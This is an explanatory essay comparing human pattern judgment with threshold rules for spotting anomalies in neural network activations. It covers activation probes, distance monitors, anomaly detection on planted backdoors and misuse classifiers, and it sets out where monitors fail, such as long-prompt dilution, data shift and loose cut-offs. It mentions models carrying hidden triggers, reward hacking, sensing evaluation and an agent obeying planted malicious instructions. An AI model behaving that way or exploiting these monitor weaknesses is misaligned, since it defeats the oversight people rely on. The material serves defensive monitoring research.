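# Human Pattern Judgment versus Threshold Rules for Detecting Anomalies Inside AI Models

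## What does it mean to judge by resemblance or by a threshold?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its developers specify how it learns but not what it learns, so it can pick up faulty behavior that ordinary testing misses. To find such faults, a person can study a picture of the network's internal activity and judge whether it resembles activity already known to be healthy or faulty. Alternatively, a program can compute a number from the same activity and raise an alarm when the number passes a fixed cut-off. Radiologists and psychologists faced this choice long before AI researchers did, and much of the relevant evidence comes from their work.

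### What people look at inside a network

An *activation* is the number that one unit outputs for one input. A layer of 256 units produces 256 activations for each image, which researchers treat as a single point in a 256-dimensional activation space. In a language model, each layer produces a list of activations for every word or word fragment, so even a short sentence yields a large table. A pattern of activations is many of these numbers taken together.

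Some single units are easy to interpret. *Curve Detectors*, an article on image-recognition networks, reports that every vision model its authors had explored in detail contained units that detect curves. Other units are harder to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that is highly active for both cars and cats. A popular explanation is that networks store more properties than they have units, so several properties must share a unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established for large language models.

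Because of such mixed units, researchers now mostly work with *features*. A feature is a unit or a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a feature must predict the property and changing the feature must change the model's behavior in the expected way. They add that networks may rely on concepts that people have no words for, which would make faults harder to recognize by eye.

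A *circuit* is a set of connected features or larger components that together carry out one computation. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) introduced the study of circuits in image models. A well-known example from language models is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another) help the model learn from examples in its prompt.

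People can't make sense of thousands of raw numbers by eye, so they work from displays. A heat map may color each pixel of an image by how much the output depends on it, or show how much weight a model gives to each earlier word while it processes a later one. Another common display shows the handful of inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A viewer who sees nine photographs of dogs will conclude that the feature tracks dogs. A two-dimensional projection shows activations as a scatter plot, often by keeping only the two directions along which the points spread out most. A circuit diagram draws components as nodes and the flow of information between them as arrows.

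All of these displays leave things out. A heat map of pixels does not show how the network processes them. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly do not show what it does at moderate activation, and a projection from 256 dimensions to two discards 254 of them. Circuit diagrams may capture only part of the computation. A person who judges "the activations" is therefore judging a display of them, and even a skilled judge cannot see a fault that the display omits.

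### Cut-offs and family resemblances

A *threshold rule* raises an alarm whenever an anomaly score exceeds a cut-off fixed in advance. The score is a number that grows as activations depart from a reference set. People can apply such rules without a computer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a behavior checklist.

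*Gestalt judgment* is a person's verdict on a whole pattern, given without listing and weighing its parts. Wittgenstein's discussion of games in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) helps explain how people can judge this way. He compared board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games, and found no feature common to all games. Many have winners and losers, for example, but there are none when a child throws a ball against a wall. He found only overlapping similarities, like those in build, eye color and gait among members of a family. People still use the word "game" without difficulty, though nobody has drawn its boundary. Wittgenstein allowed that one can draw a boundary for a special purpose.

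In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had 400 students list the attributes of objects from six everyday categories, such as furniture, fruit and weapons, with 20 objects in each. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 objects, and in the other two none did. Objects that shared more attributes with the rest of their category tended to be the ones earlier participants had rated more typical, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

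A threshold on Rosch and Mervis's scores can include every member of such a category, but it can also include combinations that no member has. For example, a category might have four members, each with two attributes: AB, BC, CD and DE. Rosch and Mervis gave an attribute one point for each member that has it, then scored each member by adding up the points of its attributes. Here A and E are worth one point each, and B, C and D are worth two, so the members score 3, 4, 4 and 3. A rule that requires one particular attribute excludes at least half the members. A cut-off of 3 on the summed score includes all four and excludes AE, which scores 2. But it also includes BD, which scores 4 even though no member has that pair, because the sum doesn't depend on which attributes occur together.

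So a program may still be able to recognize a category based on family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis set out to show that one can explain typicality without gestalt properties, although they conceded that an attribute's context may always affect how people perceive it. If a person's overall impression captures something that a sum of the parts misses, it may well be the arrangement of those parts.

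Arguments about human judgment and rules often treat three separate questions as one: whether a person or a machine judges, whether the judgment concerns a whole pattern or a single measurement, and whether the cut-off can move. Any combination of answers is possible. The psychologist with the checklist is a person applying a fixed cut-off to one number, while Klindt and colleagues built a machine that judges by resemblance. In an earlier experiment, people had looked at images that strongly excite a unit and then picked which of two new images would also strongly excite it. Klindt and colleagues replaced the people with a program that picks whichever new image looks more like the strongly exciting ones, using a measure of visual similarity taken from another network. For early layers, the program's choices matched the human ones fairly well.

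A person's cut-off can change without the person deciding to change it. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty, not because they get worse at detecting faults. So if a person outperforms a threshold rule in an experiment, finding out why takes further work. If the advantage comes from using the whole pattern, a better program may be able to match it.

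### Telling signal from noise

Signal detection theory can be used to compare judges of any kind. In this theory, each case produces a value on an internal scale, called the decision variable. This value is the anomaly score for a threshold rule, and for a person it might be how strange a plot looks. Anomalies usually produce higher values than normal cases, but the two ranges overlap. The judge answers "anomaly" whenever the value exceeds a *criterion*.

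Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example in which both ranges follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for noise and 2 for signals. With the criterion at 0.5, the judge flags 93.3% of signals and 30.9% of noise cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of true anomalies flagged, here 93.3%. *Specificity* is the share of normal cases left alone, here 69.1%. Moving the criterion along the same two curves gives the following:

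| Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% |

The judge's ability to tell signals from noise is the same in every row. The theory measures that ability with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, which is 2 throughout. Researchers cannot observe the curves inside a person's head, but they can recover d′ from the answers:

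d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, the hit rate is the same thing as sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. For the top row, this gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. (Psychologists often call d′ itself "sensitivity", so the word needs care when one moves between psychology and medicine.)

The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, which often looks doubtful. *AUC* relies less on that assumption. It is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. Klindt and colleagues' resemblance program reached an AUC of at most 0.71 when predicting people's choices.

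Suppose a human reviewer catches 93% of faults and an automated monitor catches 69%, as in the first and third rows of the table. The two could be equally good at telling faulty from healthy, with the reviewer raising an alarm on weaker evidence. Radiology ran into this problem in the 1940s, when radiologists were found to sometimes classify the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the disagreement remained a mystery until researchers found that it was partly due to radiologists using different criteria. A claim that people catch faults a cut-off misses therefore means little unless we know how many false alarms each produced.

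### What counts as pareidolia

Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful pattern where none exists, such as a face in a cloud. Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020) study it as a kind of visual false alarm in *Flowers in the Attic*. In their first experiment, 26 students saw patches of visual noise for 180 milliseconds each and said whether a face was present. Half of the patches contained a faint face, and the rest were pure noise. The students did the same for flowers. Their average sensitivity (d′) was only 0.28 for faces and 0.79 for flowers. On average they leaned toward answering "absent", but they still reported faces in pure noise.

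A false alarm of this sort can happen in two ways. The observer may have a *lax criterion* and say "yes" on a faint hint, even though nothing looks much like a face. Such hints can still carry information, and a stricter criterion would make the observer's reports more trustworthy. Or the observer may perceive a face where there is none. This second case, a perceived signal on a noise trial, is pareidolia. If an observer perceives signals just as often and just as strongly in noise as in real cases, those perceptions carry no information. The two curves then coincide, d′ is 0 and AUC is 0.5. A stricter criterion cannot help, because it removes true and false reports in equal proportion, and vivid impressions are no more likely to be correct than faint ones.

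Even an observer with a high d′, who separates signal from noise well, will occasionally see a pattern that is not there (pareidolia). One such error does not make the observer's judgments useless, and only a series of cases with known answers can show how useful they are.

Separating what people see from what they report is harder than the definition suggests. If everything looks slightly more like a face to one person than to another, both of that person's curves shift upward and the calculated criterion comes out lower, as if the person had relaxed their standard. *Negative mood invites psychotic false perception in dementia* describes patients' "bias to see faces", as opposed to poor eyesight or perception, but that bias could affect what patients see as much as how they answer. Some evidence suggests that lax standards don't fully explain why people report faces that aren't there. *Anomalous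 visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* compared people's proneness to pareidolia with the criterion they had used on images that did contain faces. Two experiments gave moderate evidence that proneness and criterion were unrelated when the faces were hard to see.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

When anomalies are rare, even a judge with an excellent d′ can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a monitor catches 95% of anomalies but wrongly flags 1% of normal cases. Among a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 anomalies and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal cases. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1 in 106, would be real. Yet the monitor is very good by the usual measures, with a d′ of about 4 and an AUC above 0.99 on the bell-curve assumption. For even half of its alarms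 to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 1 normal case in 10,000.

The same calculation applies to people. A researcher who flags 95% of anomalies and 1% of normal cases because "something looks off" will also be wrong more than 99% of the time when they flag a case. The problem is easier to overlook in a person, who sees far fewer cases. Someone who looks through 200 randomly chosen plots can expect two false alarms, and there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the plots shows an anomaly.

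The odds are much better if the person looks only at cases that are already suspicious. After the discovery about differing criteria, radiologists were told to check all images with a lax criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. If a reviewer with the same 95% and 1% rates checks the monitor's 10,094 alarms, about 90 real anomalies and 100 false alarms remain, close to even odds. This estimate depends on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the monitor's. If the normal cases that trigger the monitor also tend to look strange to a person, the reviewer will rule out far fewer of them.

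## How do threshold monitors on activations work, and what do they miss?

A threshold monitor can score an input by how far its activations lie from those of inputs that researchers trust to be normal. It can also use a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on labeled examples of the property they want to detect. AI companies now run probes on live traffic to catch misuse. Distance scores appear mostly in research, although they are closer to what people do when they say a plot looks unlike the healthy ones.

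### Distance from a trusted set

To build a distance monitor, researchers collect a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. They run the model on these inputs and record the activations at one or more layers. From the recordings they compute the mean, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which holds the variance of each activation and describes how each pair of activations varies together. A new input with activations x then gets the score

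D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. The Σ⁻¹ in the middle makes a departure count for more in directions where normal activations vary little.

Consider two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. On a scatterplot, normal cases form a narrow band along the rising diagonal. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when either feature goes beyond 3 in either direction. It passes the point (2, −2), because 2 is an unremarkable value for each feature taken alone. But these features nearly always rise and fall together, and here they have moved in opposite directions. The formula gives

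D²(2, −2) = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80

D²(2, 2) = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². To see why the scores are so far apart, look at the difference between the two features. Its variance is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45, and a difference of 4 is almost nine standard deviations from normal. If normal cases follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a cut-off of 9.2 flags 1% of them. About 12% of normal cases score higher than (2, 2), and practically none score higher than (2, −2).

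A person looking at the scatterplot would see at once that (2, −2) lies off the band. Two separate limits miss this point because they are a poor choice of score here. A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance catches it, so the example doesn't show that people can see anomalies that threshold rules can't detect. The Mahalanobis distance also extends to thousands of activations, which no scatterplot can show. However, when the trusted set contains fewer inputs than the layer has activations, Σ has no inverse and researchers need a workaround.

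The Mahalanobis distance also misses some anomalies. If normal cases lie evenly around a circle, their mean is the center, where there are no normal cases. A point at the center scores 0, while every normal case scores 2. A person would notice the lone point immediately. The *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are, would also flag it. Human vision therefore sometimes appears to beat threshold rules only because the score was badly chosen, so a fair comparison needs to include several scores.

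### Trained probes

The usual baseline, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it, is logistic regression on the activations of one layer:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Training on labeled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number p between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds the cut-off. The probe therefore measures how far the activations point in the direction that best separated the labeled examples.

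A language model produces a new x for every token (a word or word fragment), so the designers also have to decide how to combine many scores into one. The simplest probe tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the weighted sum over the whole prompt. Other probes take the highest score of any token or short stretch of text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network, which updates a running memory as the conversation continues.

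A distance monitor needs only normal examples and can in principle flag a fault that nobody anticipated, but it also flags harmless oddities. A probe needs examples of the fault and responds little to unusual activity unrelated to what it learned, so a probe for hacking requests gives operators little information about other problems.

### Choosing the cut-off

With either design, operators usually run the monitor on normal cases that weren't used to build the score. They then set the threshold so that only a tolerated share of those cases, such as 5%, exceeds it.

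The number of normal cases available limits how low a false-alarm rate a threshold monitor can guarantee. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that it takes at least 59 independent normal cases to set a cut-off that, with 95% confidence, will flag no more than 5% of future normal cases. If operators use the highest score in their sample as the cut-off, it will be too low only if every case in the sample fell below the top 5% of the normal range. With n cases, the chance of that is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The same calculation for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, roughly what the rare fault in the previous section required, gives about 30,000 normal cases, which is more hand-checked examples of healthy activity than anyone has for most faults.

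The tolerated false-alarm rate is also a value judgment, as it is for a fixed cut-off in mammography. Kramár and colleagues choose the cut-off that minimizes a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Anthropic was more willing to accept false alarms with its Claude Fable models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated in June 2026 that Fable 5's safeguards fired on roughly 5% of a user's natural queries. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 but kept a wide safety margin, accepting that its classifiers would still block some harmless requests.

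### What AI companies run

Findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam to detect cyber misuse in long sessions where the model acts as an agent. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of normal sessions in a calibration set.

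| Monitor | Test material | Harmful cases caught | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Very long prompts | 97.0% | 1.2% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Multi-turn conversations | 73.8% | 11.5% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Agent sessions | 93.1% of passages | 5.4% of sessions |
| Alfano and colleagues | Isolated requests | 78.7% | 5.7% |

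The two companies used different test material, so the table does not show whose probe is better. The harmless multi-turn conversations, for example, were all about security and were designed to resemble attacks.

Even at the lowest false-alarm rate here, most alarms would be false if misuse is rare. If 1 short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 in 78 alarms from Google's probe would be real. Both Google and Anthropic have therefore studied cascades, in which a probe that requires little compute screens everything and a slower model, rather than a person, examines the cases where the probe's result is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by passing about 8% of prompts to a language model, although the uncertainty was wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which screens for help with chemical, biological,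 radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

Probes also monitor three categories of cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. Goodfire intends these probes for real-time use at scale.

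Some cut-offs apply to a judge's score instead of a value computed by formula. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 knew it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts tied awareness of the test to a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts scored that high. cheema objects that the published wording leaves unclear how common such awareness was. Adding a cut-off does not make a judgment precise if readers disagree about what the score measures.

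### Tests on planted faults

The designers of a misuse probe can describe in advance what they are looking for. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is harder because it aims to flag outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process, even if nobody knows what that process looks like and the outputs seem fine. Researchers test these methods with a *planted fault*, a defect they train into a model so that they know the right answer for every case.

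Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a question came with an "Alice-like" name and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it came with a "Bob-like" name. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions, city populations and text sentiment. Earlier experiments had used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type, which made most of the tasks harder for the detector they checked.

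The detectors learned what normal activity looks like from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to tell Alice-like from Bob-like behavior on hard questions with twelve new names of each type. Johnston and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and several other scores. They applied these to raw activations and also to *attribution* measurements, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if one altered part of its internal activity. The Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an average AUC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but the averages hide large differences between tasks:

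| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The "best" columns also overstate performance, because you can only pick the best detector for a task after seeing the answers. Llama's result on science questions means little, because the model never learned the two behaviors there. It did learn them for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly on those tasks.

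EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, found a ratio that predicted well whether a detector would succeed. The ratio is the squared distance between the center of the normal activations and the center of the faulty ones, divided by the total variance of all the activations. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and that few did badly where it was above 0.1. So the methods find faults that shift activations a lot relative to their ordinary variation, but a fault can change a model's answers without causing such a large shift. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

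### Misses caused by the score

More elaborate scores on the same activations didn't help much. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their AUCs. EleutherAI also tried a normalizing flow (a network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one) and a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time). Both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance.

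A different sort of measurement can do much better. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, leave the activations aside and test whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as trusted inputs do. Their method works as follows:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random.
2. For each copy, it records the loss (a measure of error) on every trusted input. It does the same for the new input, treating the original model's answer as the correct one.
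3. It computes how strongly the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted inputs.

A weak correlation suggests that the model processed the new input differently. In one test, Keenan and colleagues trained a model to reply with a hostile phrase when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and to answer normally otherwise. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of 0.55, close to guessing, while the new method reached 0.98. With a simpler trigger, a fixed tag in the prompt, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.78 and 0.97, depending on the model and how long it had been trained, and the new method scored at least 0.99.

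The software-engineer fault was therefore detectable, but not with that distance. The method that found it never used the activations, so its success doesn't show that a person looking at them would have found the fault. The method also needs many runs of the model per input, plus extra computation to generate the altered copies, while a distance monitor usually needs one run. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a less computationally demanding monitor, then confirming with their method.

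There is some evidence that plots can show patterns that scores miss. In an earlier report on the quirky Mistral models, EleutherAI drew UMAP plots, which place high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbors together. For the population task, a plot of attribution measurements from the first layer clearly separated normal from faulty cases, but the local outlier factor did not do especially well on the same measurements. This surprised the researchers, since both methods depend on which points are close together.

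But the researchers had colored the points by true status. Someone without the colors would have seen groups of points and had to guess which group, if any, was faulty. Plots of the raw activations in the same layer also showed strong clusters that matched none of the categories the researchers were tracking. On the sentiment task, plots of the middle layer showed no separation between normal and faulty cases, and the scores based on activations also did poorly.

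### Misses caused by the cut-off

A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss nearly all the faults, because AUC averages performance over every possible cut-off and operators use only one. Gao tested this with an AI agent that read material containing planted malicious instructions, using a probe to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe ranked individual attempts with an AUC of 0.92, but at a cut-off meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had misbehaved at least once.

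Part of the explanation is that a case with ten attempts has ten chances to set off a false alarm. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, 40% of harmless cases would trigger at least one alarm. Keeping the false-alarm rate for whole cases to 5% therefore requires a much stricter cut-off than for single attempts. The cut-off used here was stricter than necessary, since the probe raised no false alarms, and a looser cut-off, meant for a 10% limit, caught 4 of the 38 cases and still raised none. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as insufficiently supported. In another of Gao's tests, on spotting high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 64% of those inputs at the 5% setting.

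Other monitors lack a dependable cut-off. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports on a probe that compares vulnerable code with its repaired version. On unfamiliar types of weakness, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher 61–67% of the time. That may help someone choose between two versions, but it doesn't show whether a single piece of code should raise an alarm. According to the paper, an absolute cut-off is the main step still needed before deployment.

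*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents AMS, a scanner that applies a cut-off to whole models. Safety training pushes the activations for harmful content away from those for harmless content. AMS measures this gap, and a small gap suggests that somebody has removed or altered the safety training. The researchers tested 14 models, each time setting the cut-off on 13 and applying it to the one left out. They classified 10 correctly. Even if the 14 were a random sample of models, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

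The gap was also hard to measure. When the researchers resampled their data, the typical 95% confidence interval for a model's gap was 3.4 units wide. Models without safety training had gaps between 0.5 and 1.4, and the largest gap in the paper's summary is 5.45, so resampling moved many results across the cut-off. The model with that largest gap complied with 97% of harmful test requests. Its activations still had the structure that AMS uses as a sign of safety, so a better cut-off would not have caught it.

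### Misses caused by shifted data

A cut-off that works on the calibration data can fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, in which the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. A 200-token request makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average.

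Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Tests on short prompts had barely revealed the flaw in simple averaging.

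In the quirky-model experiments, the science questions shifted by accident. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions, from which the detectors learned what was normal, and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even healthy test cases looked unlike the trusted set. In Gao's agent experiment, where the shift was milder, cut-offs meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% with one monitor and 20% with another. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce an excess as large as the first monitor's less than 0.2% of the time.

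A shift in the inputs can also make a monitor look better than it did in calibration. Alfano and colleagues used a cut-off that flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in their main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A published false-alarm rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the monitor.

Plots may be useful here even when they can't reveal the fault. On the population task, EleutherAI plotted a middle layer's activations along the directions in which they varied most. One direction separated normal from faulty cases, and another separated trusted cases from normal test cases, perhaps because it tracked city size. Anyone running a monitor can color trusted and new cases differently without knowing which are faulty. If the two groups lie apart, the old cut-off needs checking.

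### Anomalies visible only across many cases

Some faults are too slight to detect in a single case but become detectable when many cases deviate in the same direction. EleutherAI compared scores calculated from each case alone with scores that could be calculated using the whole batch of test cases, with no labels showing which were faulty. On Mistral, the best single-case score reached an average AUC of 0.87, and the best batch score reached 0.94.

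The batch score, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted cases have the same variance in every direction, then finds directions in which the test cases vary more. If a fault moves the activations of many test cases the same way, it increases the batch's variance in that direction. The score gives extra weight to distance along that direction, so a shift that would be unremarkable in a single case counts for more.

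Keenan and colleagues also got better results from judging cases in batches, in their case on image classifiers with planted faults. They rated each method from 0 to 1, rewarding it for stopping the faulty behavior and penalizing it for losing accuracy on normal images. Their best single-case version averaged 0.93. A batch version, which scored each image by its distance to its neighbors on a UMAP map, averaged 0.97. For both versions, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest rating, which isn't possible with unlabeled cases.

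A person who studies a scatterplot of a thousand cases is also judging a batch. If they find faults that a single-case monitor misses, the advantage may come from seeing the cases together, so a fair test would compare their judgment with a batch score.

Batches help most when the faulty cases are common and alike. The quirky-model tests met both conditions, since Bob-like cases were a substantial part of the test data and all followed one rule of thumb on each task. Suppose a fault moves activations by four standard deviations in one direction. If half the cases have the fault, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5, which is easy to detect. If 1 case in 10,000 has it, the variance rises only to 1.0016, and in a batch of 100,000 cases chance alone would often produce a bigger change.

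## When can expert judgment by resemblance be trusted over a rule?

Psychologists and physicians have compared expert judgment with formulas since the 1950s, on tasks from admitting graduate students to diagnosing blood clots. Their results seem to conflict, because formulas nearly always match or beat experts in psychology studies, while diagnostic rules rarely beat doctors in medical ones. Differences in the information available to the experts and the formulas, and in the cut-offs used for each, explain much of this conflict. None of these studies had people inspect the inside of a neural network, so they apply to inspecting activations only by analogy.

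### How remembered cases produce a verdict

According to the *exemplar model*, people classify a new case by comparing it with particular cases they remember, without using a rule or a summary of the category. The version that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986 treats each case as a point in a space of features and assumes that similarity falls exponentially with distance:

s(x, y) = e^(−c · d(x, y))

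Here d is the distance between two cases, and c sets how quickly similarity fades. The chance that someone calls a new case x an A is its summed similarity to the remembered A cases, divided by its summed similarity to all the remembered cases:

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)]

Suppose a doctor remembers three melanomas (dangerous skin cancers) and three harmless moles, and c is 1. A new spot lies at distance 0.5 from one melanoma, 3 from the other two, and 1.5 from each mole. Its similarities to the melanomas are 0.61, 0.05 and 0.05, which total 0.71. Its similarity to each mole is 0.22, for a total of 0.67. The model therefore gives a 51% chance that the doctor says "melanoma", even though the spot is closer to the moles on average. If the doctor had never seen the closest melanoma, the chance would be only 13%.

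Memory for whole cases also keeps information that a sum of attributes loses. The category in the first section had the members AB, BC, CD and DE, and the summed score wrongly let in BD. Suppose instead that someone remembers the four members and measures distance as the number of attributes on which two cases differ. BD differs from every member on two attributes, so its summed similarity is 4e⁻², or 0.54. Every actual member scores at least 1.17, mainly because it matches itself in memory. A cut-off of 1 would let in all four members and keep BD out. A program can do this sum as easily as a person, and the local outlier factor from the previous section uses a similar idea.

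The model can assign a case to a category with high probability even when the case resembles nothing in memory, which is a weakness for detecting anomalies. For example, a case at distance 10 from the only remembered A and 12 from the only remembered B resembles neither, but the formula still gives an 88% chance of "A" because it only compares the two distances. To notice that a case is unlike anything seen before, a person or program has to check whether its total similarity to the remembered cases is too low, which is itself a threshold rule.

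### Doctors who diagnose by likeness

Skin diagnosis is a good test of the exemplar model because doctors do much of it by eye. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which medical residents and general practitioners saw cases of skin disease and later diagnosed new ones. The doctors did better on a new case if they had already seen one that looked like it. An earlier case of the same disease that looked different helped less, so having the disease in mind doesn't fully explain the benefit. Trouble recalling disease names doesn't explain it either, because the test was multiple choice and always listed the right answer.

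Likeness to an earlier case still influenced the doctors' diagnoses after two weeks. It affected both those who gave a quick first impression and those who had to argue for particular alternatives before choosing. People asked to reason carefully about a plot of activations may therefore still be reacting to the last plot that looked similar.

Resemblance helped in this experiment because the similar cases had the same disease, but it can also mislead. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) taught people diagnostic rules for skin disease using examples, and the choice of examples substantially biased their later diagnostic accuracy. So people who have learned a rule may still judge partly by the cases used to teach it. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts still made a significant share of their errors on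 slides that residents found relatively easy. Experts who had simply mastered more complicated rules should rarely fail on such slides. Norman and colleagues attribute these errors to confusion with similar past cases.

Likeness to whole cases accounts for only about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology studies, according to *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*. Dore, Brooks and colleagues, in *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis*, point to evidence that a single familiar-looking feature can also sway people. A person who says that a whole pattern "looks wrong" may therefore have recognized only one part of it.

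Training changes how similar things look to people. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without medical training rated how similar skin lesions looked, learned to sort them into ten categories, and then rated them again. Learning the categories changed their ratings. In the exemplar model, this means that learning adds cases to memory and also makes them more or less similar to each other. Wrong labels in training could distort later judgments of similarity.

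### Whole patterns against checklists in melanoma

Many doctors learn to look for melanoma with the ABCD checklist: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied color, and a diameter above about six millimeters. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* cites research suggesting that explicit rules like this work poorly in dermatology, and that skill depends more on recognizing patterns. Harmless and dangerous lesions overlap on all four features, which limits any rule based on them.

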